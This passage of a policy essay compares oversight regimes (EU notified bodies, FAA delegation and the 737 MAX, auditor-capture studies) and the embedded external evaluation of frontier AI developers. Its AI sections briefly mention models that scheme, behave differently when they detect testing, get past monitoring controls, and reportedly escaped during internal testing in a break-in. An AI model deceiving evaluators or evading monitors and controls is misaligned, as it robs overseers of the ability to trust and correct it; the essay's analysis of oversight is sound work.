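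The reporters learned more about how these companies win business than about how well they examine devices. How they win business is still a serious concern, because a device's maker has a reason to look for a lenient notified body, and a single one can let a dangerous device into the whole EU market, as one lenient authority once could with a polluting car.

### What the EU repaired

The European Commission first tightened the rules for designating and supervising notified bodies in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 920/2013* (2013). The full reform came in the 2017 regulation, which has applied since May 2021.

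A national authority can no longer designate a notified body on its own, which makes it harder for a country to approve a weak one. Authorities from three member states assess the applicant together, and a group formed by the Commission and the member states gives final approval, according to Fimea's *Designation of notified bodies*. This resembles the European Medicines Agency's system, in which several countries check one another's work, except that here they check the body that does the testing rather than the product.

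The regulation also requires the notified body to visit without warning at least once every five years and normally to test a sample of the devices, which might have caught PIP. For the riskiest class, the notified body must also test essential materials during its regular surveillance and, where appropriate, compare the quantities the manufacturer bought with the number of devices it finished. A manufacturer that had bought too little medical-grade silicone for its output would then have had to explain where the rest came from.

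Public experts now review some of the notified bodies' judgements. For certain high-risk devices, including new types of implant, the notified body sends its assessment of the clinical evidence to an independent panel run by the European Medicines Agency. The panel can issue an opinion within 60 days. The notified body may reject the advice but must justify doing so.

The manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body. The regulation tries to limit the effect of this inside the notified body by making its senior managers responsible for impartiality and by forbidding it to link assessors' pay to the results. This should prevent assessors from earning more for passing a device, but the notified body can still lose a customer if it fails one. Economists have run experiments on changing who pays an auditor, but the EU kept the system in which the manufacturer pays.

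The stricter system had less capacity, at least at first. So many devices needed new certificates that the EU extended the original deadline in 2023 to avoid shortages, according to Team-NB (2023), the notified bodies' association. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a broader revision that would replace the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews by notified bodies. The cost of certification is a political issue because small and medium-sized firms make up about 90 per cent of Europe's more than 38,000 medical technology companies, according to the proposal published by the Council of the EU. But a lighter review may not require the notified body to look at the whole file again, as renewal does.

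The AI Act uses notified bodies for some high-risk AI systems, such as certain facial recognition systems, but not for frontier models, which the AI Office supervises directly. The outside evaluators that frontier developers hire have less power than notified bodies, because developers do not need their approval to sell a model. Developers therefore have less to gain from finding a lenient evaluator, though a favourable report could still help them with regulators and customers.

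### How Boeing employees act for the FAA

Aircraft manufacturers in the United States need the FAA's approval for each new design. The manufacturer first writes certification plans, which set out the safety rules that apply and the tests or analyses that will show the aircraft meets them. The FAA then accepts the plans, judges the evidence and confirms that the design complies, or it can delegate these decisions to a unit inside the company under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA).

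Boeing pays the engineers in its unit, but they must apply the FAA's rules when they act for the agency. In an older version of the system, the FAA appointed individual engineers and dealt with them directly. Since 2009, Boeing has selected and managed them itself.

After two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, the FAA asked an independently chaired team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight-control system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that Boeing's ODA unit, which did the certification work the FAA had delegated, had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45. Only 24 of those were engineers, and some had little experience. The office assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's five airliner programmes, and they had to supervise the delegated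 work as well as judge the work the FAA had kept.

### The flight-control software of the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was an updated version of an aircraft the FAA first approved in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When an external sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

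In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. In March 2019 the same kind of fault triggered it four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

At the start of the project, the FAA let Boeing's unit accept about 40 per cent of the certification plans, and it delegated more as work progressed. The international reviewers did not think this was common practice at other manufacturers. The FAA at first kept the safety documents that covered MCAS but later delegated those too.

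The rules for updating an existing aircraft also let Boeing control what the FAA would examine closely. The FAA relied on Boeing to identify the significant changes, and Boeing did not identify MCAS as one, according to *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021).

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee's investigators found no evidence that any of the four Boeing representatives who knew about the test had told the FAA, though the rules did not require Boeing to do so.

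In June 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system. According to their minutes, calling it new might have "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing engineer who was supposed to represent the FAA agreed with the plan.

Boeing first intended MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, but test flights showed that the aircraft also handled poorly at low speed as it approached a stall. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that let the software move the stabiliser further at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed to this did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

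The FAA's flight-test staff knew that MCAS now worked at lower speeds, but key certification engineers did not, and Boeing had sent no documents describing the change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). The FAA was therefore partly responsible for the failure. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that Boeing had also given the software a less critical safety rating, which let the company avoid more complex assessments.

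The information that the FAA's engineers did receive was scattered across many long documents, several of them updates of papers about the previous 737. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, too late to influence the design, and the important assumptions were in internal Boeing papers. Boeing stopped updating its safety assessment at revision C of the software's requirements, before it added the low-speed function in revision D. The FAA certified the aircraft with revision E.

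Some of the assumptions needed an expert to question them. Boeing classed a certain MCAS failure as "hazardous", so the chance of it had to be no more than one in 10 million. The company multiplied two probabilities to meet that limit:

P(system fails) × P(aircraft is in the relevant flight conditions) ≤ 10⁻⁷

Boeing set the second probability at 10⁻³, or one in a thousand. The system itself could then fail with a probability of up to 10⁻⁴, a thousand times the overall limit. The international reviewers objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance on choosing test flights and that the industry did not normally use it this way. Boeing also assumed that repeated activations would be no worse than a single one, because pilots would correct the aircraft each time. In both crashes, repeated activations left the pilots unable to recover.

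The FAA began asking detailed questions about MCAS in January 2019, nearly 20 months after the aircraft entered service. Its staff concluded that even an independent reviewer could not have fully understood the software from the safety assessment Boeing had submitted. The international team believed the FAA would probably have obtained a safer design if it had been more involved in certifying MCAS.

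### Pressure on Boeing's representatives

Boeing's representatives did sometimes see the problem. In 2015 one asked whether a single faulty sensor could make MCAS malfunction, and in 2016 one raised concerns about MCAS activating repeatedly. Boeing did not properly address these concerns, and the FAA did not hear about them.

The way Boeing organised the unit may help explain this. Engineers were supposed to try to resolve questions inside the unit first. They could contact the FAA directly only about limited technical matters, and then had to send the unit a summary of the conversation. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

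The House committee's Democratic staff blamed regulatory capture in their report. The international team used milder language and put more weight on poor communication and a shortage of experienced staff. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the Boeing unit's structure did not make its staff independent enough. All three investigations found that the FAA did not properly understand MCAS when it approved the aircraft.

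More public engineers would not have solved every problem. The House committee also described cases in which the FAA had experts who could judge the design, but managers overruled them and sided with Boeing. One case concerned lightning protection on the 787.

### The case for delegation

The FAA and its predecessors have used private designees in some form since the 1920s, and Congress has repeatedly expanded the practice since it created the agency in 1958. The Department of Transportation, defending the system, pointed out that Congress told the FAA in 2018 to delegate more. Most aviation authorities delegate some of this work. The FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators in 2019 that European regulators delegated even more than the FAA did (Roll Call's *FAA administrator defends decisions on Boeing 737 Max* (2019)).

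Flying also became very safe during this period. When the international team reported in 2019, airliners had recently averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide, and one passenger had died in a US airline accident in more than ten years. Elwell argued that delegation had "consistently produced safe aircraft designs for decades", according to the Associated Press's *FAA defends its reliance on aircraft makers to certify jets* (2019). The record shows that delegation can exist alongside excellent safety, but not how much it contributed, because better engines, pilot training and accident investigation also made flying safer.

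Elwell's strongest argument was that doing all certification in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion, or $180,000 per employee (Aviation Today, 2019). Even with the money, the FAA would have to find thousands of engineers who knew the latest aircraft as well as their designers did.

But the FAA could have expanded its oversight with far fewer than 10,000 more staff. Doubling the office that oversaw Boeing would have taken another 45 people. The international reviewers accepted extensive delegation as long as the FAA stayed sufficiently involved, and recommended that it take a more direct part in the areas most critical to safety. Other authorities publish criteria for choosing what to examine themselves, such as how dangerous a failure would be and how new the design is. The reviewers thought MCAS should have qualified as new because it differed in important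 ways from an earlier version on a military tanker.

An AI regulator could use similar criteria, but it would need its own way to find out what is new. If the developer decides which changes to report, the regulator may never learn of one that should be tested.

### The 2020 law and the 2024 accident

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information and gives the FAA a role in approving the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. For critical systems, the FAA must check the assumptions about how people will behave before it delegates certain safety findings. The law also allows larger fines for pressuring these employees, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. In February 2021, the FAA announced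 that Boeing would pay $1.21 million, a very small sum for a company of its size, to settle two cases that included allegations of such pressure.

On 5 January 2024, a panel that filled an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. The mistake was made in building the aircraft, not in approving its design, so the accident is weak evidence about whether the new certification rules had worked. It did show that the FAA also had to monitor production at the factory.

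The following month, an expert panel required by the 2020 law published its review of Boeing's safety culture. Staff with delegated duties were unclear about their role and feared retaliation for speaking up, according to AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone (FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024)).

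In October 2024 the Department of Transportation OIG (2024) reported that changes to the FAA's review process had delayed the agency's response to allegations of undue pressure at Boeing. FAA managers had started a request to expand the Boeing unit's powers without knowing that investigations into such allegations were still open. The design rules were also slow to change. In June 2026, two of the 14 recommendations from the OIG's 2021 report were still open, including one to update the rule on changes to existing aircraft.

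Meanwhile, the FAA had taken back some of the work. Each new aircraft needs a certificate confirming that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it returned part of that power, with Boeing and the FAA issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. The agency said this would give its inspectors more time to watch production. Alternating also lets the inspectors regularly compare their findings with Boeing's, which they could not do if the company issued every certificate.

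## Private evaluators and auditors of frontier AI

A developer can release a frontier AI model whatever private evaluators find. Unlike the Boeing engineers who can approve part of an aircraft on the FAA's behalf, these evaluators have no authority to approve a model for a regulator. But their access has grown quickly. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices, and from 2028 Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year, though in both cases the developer chooses who examines it.

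### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

Most evaluators specialise. METR measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks by themselves, and examines how developers control the agents they use internally. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while secretly pursuing a different goal. Irregular tests models for hacking ability, SecureBio tests them for biological risks, and Transluce studies behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire analyses the calculations inside a model.

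Developers used private evaluators well before they offered them office space. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (later Irregular) had tested both early versions of its o3 model and the version it planned to launch. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of scheming, hacking, laboratory planning and long tasks performed independently, and let the evaluators use their own methods.

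Private evaluators are funded in different ways. METR is a nonprofit that relies on donations. Transluce, also a nonprofit, is charging no fee for its current work at OpenAI, but OpenAI will pay for the computing, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire is a company that OpenAI reportedly considered buying for more than $5 billion (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down.

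An evaluator that charges nothing can still depend on the developer for models and computing power. Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as money the evaluator controls until it runs out, but computing credits from a provider as only partly under its control. They also argue that an independent evaluator must be able to repeat its tests and keep working over time, as well as publish freely. A developer can prevent the repeat tests and the continued work by withdrawing access.

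In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. Social ties are hard to avoid in a field this small, but the objection about revocable authority is harder to answer because METR cannot fix the problem itself.

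### Why evaluators want to work inside the company

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before its release. Many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

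Apollo Research wants to do embedded work, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the break-in at Hugging Face supports the conclusion, because OpenAI's models escaped during internal testing and even a perfect test of the finished product would have come too late.

### How an embedded assessment works

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that, before an embedded assessment begins, the developer and the evaluators agree on the scope, the access, the protection of secrets and the rules for publishing. The paper recommends covering at least how the company monitors its own AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models develop unwanted aims during training. The agreement should also protect evaluators from lawsuits over work within the agreed scope.

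Evaluators working inside a developer use its systems, staff and documents. They might attack a monitoring system to see what it misses, ask its engineers where they think it is weak, and check their answers against the incident logs. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar work. A developer that refuses a request should explain why. Company laptops, activity logs and limits on what evaluators can take away reduce the risk of a leak.

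The length of an evaluator's visit matters a great deal. METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six. They had to examine about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used roughly $400,000 of computing credits. They still could not question the model involved or directly access data from the relevant systems.

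Evaluators with embedded access have already found weaknesses in a developer's internal monitoring. But a company may change its models and controls within weeks of a visit, so Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence. The main drawback is that evaluators may grow close to the people they judge. To reduce that risk, their colleagues outside the company could review their findings.

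The paper recommends regular visits where a continuous presence is not yet practical, with extra visits after a serious incident or a major change. If the developer decides each time whether to invite evaluators, it may invite them mostly when it expects a good result. Surprise visits would show how the developer normally works, but they are hard to arrange when every visitor needs vetting, equipment and supervision.

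At the end of an evaluation, the developer reads a draft of the report, corrects factual errors and asks for redactions. Charnock and colleagues would let it remove sensitive information but not embarrassing conclusions. Under their proposal, evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter and say whether the redactions affected their findings. The developer would then publish a plan for addressing the findings. Serious problems would go to a senior employee responsible for safety, and then to the board if that person did not resolve them.

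The paper also discusses sending the most serious findings to a government body, but says this may be difficult while participation is voluntary. Developers face other legal risks. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could likewise order a developer to hand over an AI evaluator's notes. A company that invites scrutiny therefore takes on risks that a more secretive rival avoids, which is a good argument for requiring all developers to accept scrutiny.

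### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar promise.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's work, with less access and narrower rights to publish.

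A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first four assessors. Their terms vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team, the largest whose size is public.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
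| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope | Several models and selected internal tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Redaction | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto | Information from staff conversations needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

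METR's work at OpenAI will start with the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman promised. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but took the same view of the terms.

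OpenAI has no general veto over its assessors' conclusions, but Transluce may not publish results about internal models, which works as a veto on that subject. Outsiders have the fewest other ways to learn about these models. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the company's overseers will see the results it may not publish.

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A delay is reasonable while engineers fix a security flaw, but one that lasts past a model's release would keep the findings from the public when they would be most useful.

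A company's right to redact an evaluator's report can matter more than its lack of a veto over the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers could not check whether the evidence supported the conclusions.

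Amodei had proposed narrower grounds for redaction, covering security, legal privilege, other parties' secrets and commercially sensitive information. Even these grounds might have allowed many of the same redactions, because almost anything about how a company speeds up its research is commercially sensitive.

METR has still been able to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but added that they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. After reviewing an earlier risk report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report. So the evaluators have had some influence, and social ties have not kept them silent. It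 is still unknown how they would behave if a harsh finding threatened to end the arrangement.

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. US bank regulators keep a continuous presence at institutions with assets over $500 billion, and the nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each power plant. Companies cannot ask these regulators to leave, whereas METR's staff work at Anthropic with the company's permission.

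### From pilots to audits

In January 2026 *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed a scale with four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. The best existing audits had reached only this level. At the second level, auditors see more internal information, take less on trust and examine the risks of the whole company. The paper recommends this as the next goal for the leading developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Nobody yet knows how to audit at either of the top two levels.

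Auditors' access was limited, and developers could also strongly influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and whether anyone published it, usually under private contracts. The paper proposes standard terms to stop companies from choosing an auditor because it is lenient. Auditors could change the scope of an assessment when they found something unexpected, and their conclusions would carry conditions and lapse if the model or its safeguards changed too much. Auditors would also disclose their financial relationships and wait before taking a job with a company they had audited.

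The embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI have since moved towards the second level on access. They are still much narrower than an audit of a whole company. For example, Transluce spent six weeks on one group of tests, which cannot establish whether OpenAI protects its models from theft.

Someone would also have to check the auditors. The paper recommends a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. The nonprofit would set standards, subject to government approval, and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Several contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations would gain business from a duty to hire auditors, but they would also have to answer to the new body.

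### The European code and the Illinois audit

Few governments require any evaluation. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found that only the EU imposed a binding duty on model developers, though their sample leaves out the United States and China. Almost every public evaluation body they examined lacked the power to act on its results.

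The EU's code of practice gives developers one way to meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", with exceptions, for example when a developer has searched early and found nobody suitable. The developer appoints the evaluator and normally pays any fee. It also sends the AI Office a report on the model, which should include the evaluators' reports where confidentiality allows. The office plans to score evaluators and has legal powers to test the model itself, so it can check their work if it has the staff.

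Illinois takes a different approach in SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. From 2028 they must also "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with that part of the law.

The word "retain" lets the developer choose its auditor. A compliance audit also need not include a new test of the model. A company could comply fully with a framework that promised too little, much as TÜV Rheinland could meet its inspection duties without testing a breast implant. An audit would be more useful for finding a company that had promised a test and never run it.

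A state official would need the auditor's full report, since a summary could hide a weak method. The official would also need technical help to question the report. Without testers of its own, Illinois would have to ask the federal centre, another public institute or a second private evaluator to repeat an important test. The second evaluator would be more independent if the state rather than the developer hired it.

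### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, proposed that government-licensed private regulators oversee AI companies. The government would decide what AI companies must achieve, such as keeping accidents below a certain rate. The private regulators would write the detailed rules and enforce them, and every AI company would have to buy the services of one. The regulators would compete for clients, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that failed to deliver the required outcome.

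A government that wanted to stop AI models from helping novices attack computer networks could set a limit on how much help a model may give. One private regulator might test every new version of a model, while another might monitor how customers use the model and step in when they misuse it. Either could change its methods without waiting for a new law, and a regulator that found a cheaper way to meet the limit would win clients.

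Private regulators can pay more than a government department and hire faster. Several governments could also license the same regulator, so developers would not face a separate set of tests in each country. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly argues that using private auditors would avoid relying entirely on governments for expertise, capacity and agility.

The US nonprofit Fathom promotes a version of the idea under the name "independent verification organisations". An early version of a California bill, SB 813, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Certification would have been voluntary, with the legal protection as the incentive, whereas Clark and Hadfield's proposal would have required companies to take part.

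Competition among private regulators could reward leniency, as with Europe's notified bodies, and there are so few frontier developers that losing a single client could ruin a regulator. Clark and Hadfield rely on government licensing to prevent this, since a regulator that went easy on its clients would miss its targets and lose its licence.

This only works if the government can tell when a regulator has missed a target. With common accidents, it can count them. Catastrophes are too rare for that. Imagine a private regulator that oversees three developers for five years, or 15 company-years. If each company has a 1 per cent chance of a disaster each year, the chance of seeing none is

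0.99¹⁵ ≈ 86 per cent.

If lax supervision raises the yearly risk of an accident from 1 to 5 per cent, the chance of 15 years without one is still 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 per cent. The government could therefore see no accidents and renew the licence of a regulator whose clients were five times as dangerous.

A licensing authority would have to judge private regulators by evidence such as whether a model passed a hacking test or how often an agent got past its controls. Officials would have to decide whether the test was realistic, whether the evaluator had drawn out the model's full abilities, and what score was acceptable. Under SB 813, those decisions would have fallen to an attorney general's office, which would have needed to hire or borrow people who understood AI testing. A licensing authority can employ fewer testers than a regulator that runs every evaluation itself, but it needs some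 who are good enough to find flaws in the private regulators' work.

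## Capture: the evidence on who pays, chooses and employs the tester

A government may not notice for years that a private regulator has been lenient with its clients, so it matters whether the regulator has a reason to be lenient. Capture can start in three ways. The company under test may pay the tester. The tester's staff may hope to work for the company later. Or the tester may be close to local or political interests, such as a government that wants its own industry to do well.

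The risk of capture through payment is clearest when a developer chooses its own evaluator, as PIP chose TÜV Rheinland to check its breast implants. Employees who check their own company's products also face this risk, as did the Boeing staff who approved parts of the 737 MAX. A contractor that works for the regulator may also work for developers. Even a public body can depend on industry funding, as the European Medicines Agency does, although drug companies cannot choose their assessors.

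The hope of a later job with a developer can influence any tester whose skills the developer wants, whoever employs them now. Political pressure falls most directly on public staff, as in reports of White House influence over CAISI, the American testing centre. In a public network, a national agency may protect its own country's companies, though the other members can object. A contractor may want to please the government that awards its next contract.

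### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on payment comes from the state of Gujarat in western India, which since 1996 has required plants that could pollute heavily to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification over an inaccurate report.

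The regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid on average about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they and the regulator tried a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half under new rules, which made four changes:

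- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning the plant, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

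To score accuracy, the researchers calculated a gap for each pollutant:

gap = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings

They averaged the gaps separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged the two results. An auditor whose readings all matched the back-checks scored zero.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke, but in the back-checks 59 per cent were above it. Auditors had reported 73 per cent of the plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, but only 19 per cent of the back-check readings fell in that range. If plants had been cleaning up just enough to comply, the back-check readings would have clustered there too.

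Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported 39 per cent of particulate readings as just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

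Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This pattern fits the regulator's usual practice of reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

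Every plant under the new rules received all the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and some would probably have achieved little alone. If a central fund pays the fee but the plant still chooses the auditor, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment does not help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. Without back-checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent figures.

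Two comparisons suggest what separate parts of the new rules did. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. At plants under the old rules, audit firms reported more accurately after a recent back-check at one of their clients. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

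Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. They measured the effects for only two years and warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

### Bond ratings and factory inspections

Payment can also bias experts who are not inventing their figures. A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay, and a better rating lets the borrower pay less interest. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds, while Standard and Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. For four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment systems.

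*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974.

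A general improvement in the bond market cannot easily explain this, because such an improvement should have raised Moody's ratings as well. S&P also raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay it higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade. But the comparison does not establish which ratings were more accurate, since S&P might have been too harsh when investors paid.

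*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes preliminary evidence that credit raters paid by investors may favour those investors' positions, although scrutiny by sophisticated investors in the rated company can reduce the bias. For an AI regulator, this means that having someone other than the developer pay for testing only helps if the new payer wants an accurate result, and a government that has promoted a national AI company may not want one.

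Multinational companies face a similar problem when they use private auditors to check suppliers' factories for breaches of their labour standards, because sometimes the factory pays for the audit. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all by one large auditing firm. Audits found 8 per cent fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the buyer did, or 5.9 instead of 6.5 in an average audit.

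Audits also found 4 per cent fewer violations when the team included someone who had inspected the factory before. Short and colleagues controlled for the number of earlier audits, so this is not simply because factories improve after each visit. They suggest that returning auditors look for the problems they already know about and may grow too friendly with managers.

By contrast, teams with more training in auditing reported more violations, about one more for every seven extra courses the best-trained member had taken. More experienced teams also reported more, though each extra year added less than the one before. All-female and mixed teams reported 5 to 7 per cent more violations than all-male teams.

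These differences are much smaller than those in Gujarat. The study also has no back-checks, so it does not show how many violations each team missed, and a longer list of violations is not always more accurate. Who paid was not randomly assigned, but Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory at different times. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that the factories paying for their own audits were cleaner.

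They also cite research in which private auditors were less strict when they faced more competition or could sell the client other services. This raises a concern about proposals to let licensed private regulators compete for AI developers' business.

### State and federal bank examiners

Public employees can also apply the same rules in different ways. Many American banks have state charters, and a state and a federal agency take turns examining them, usually every 12 or 18 months. Examiners rate each bank's soundness from 1 (best) to 5. The law fixes the rotation in advance, so a bank cannot choose the more lenient examiner for a difficult year.

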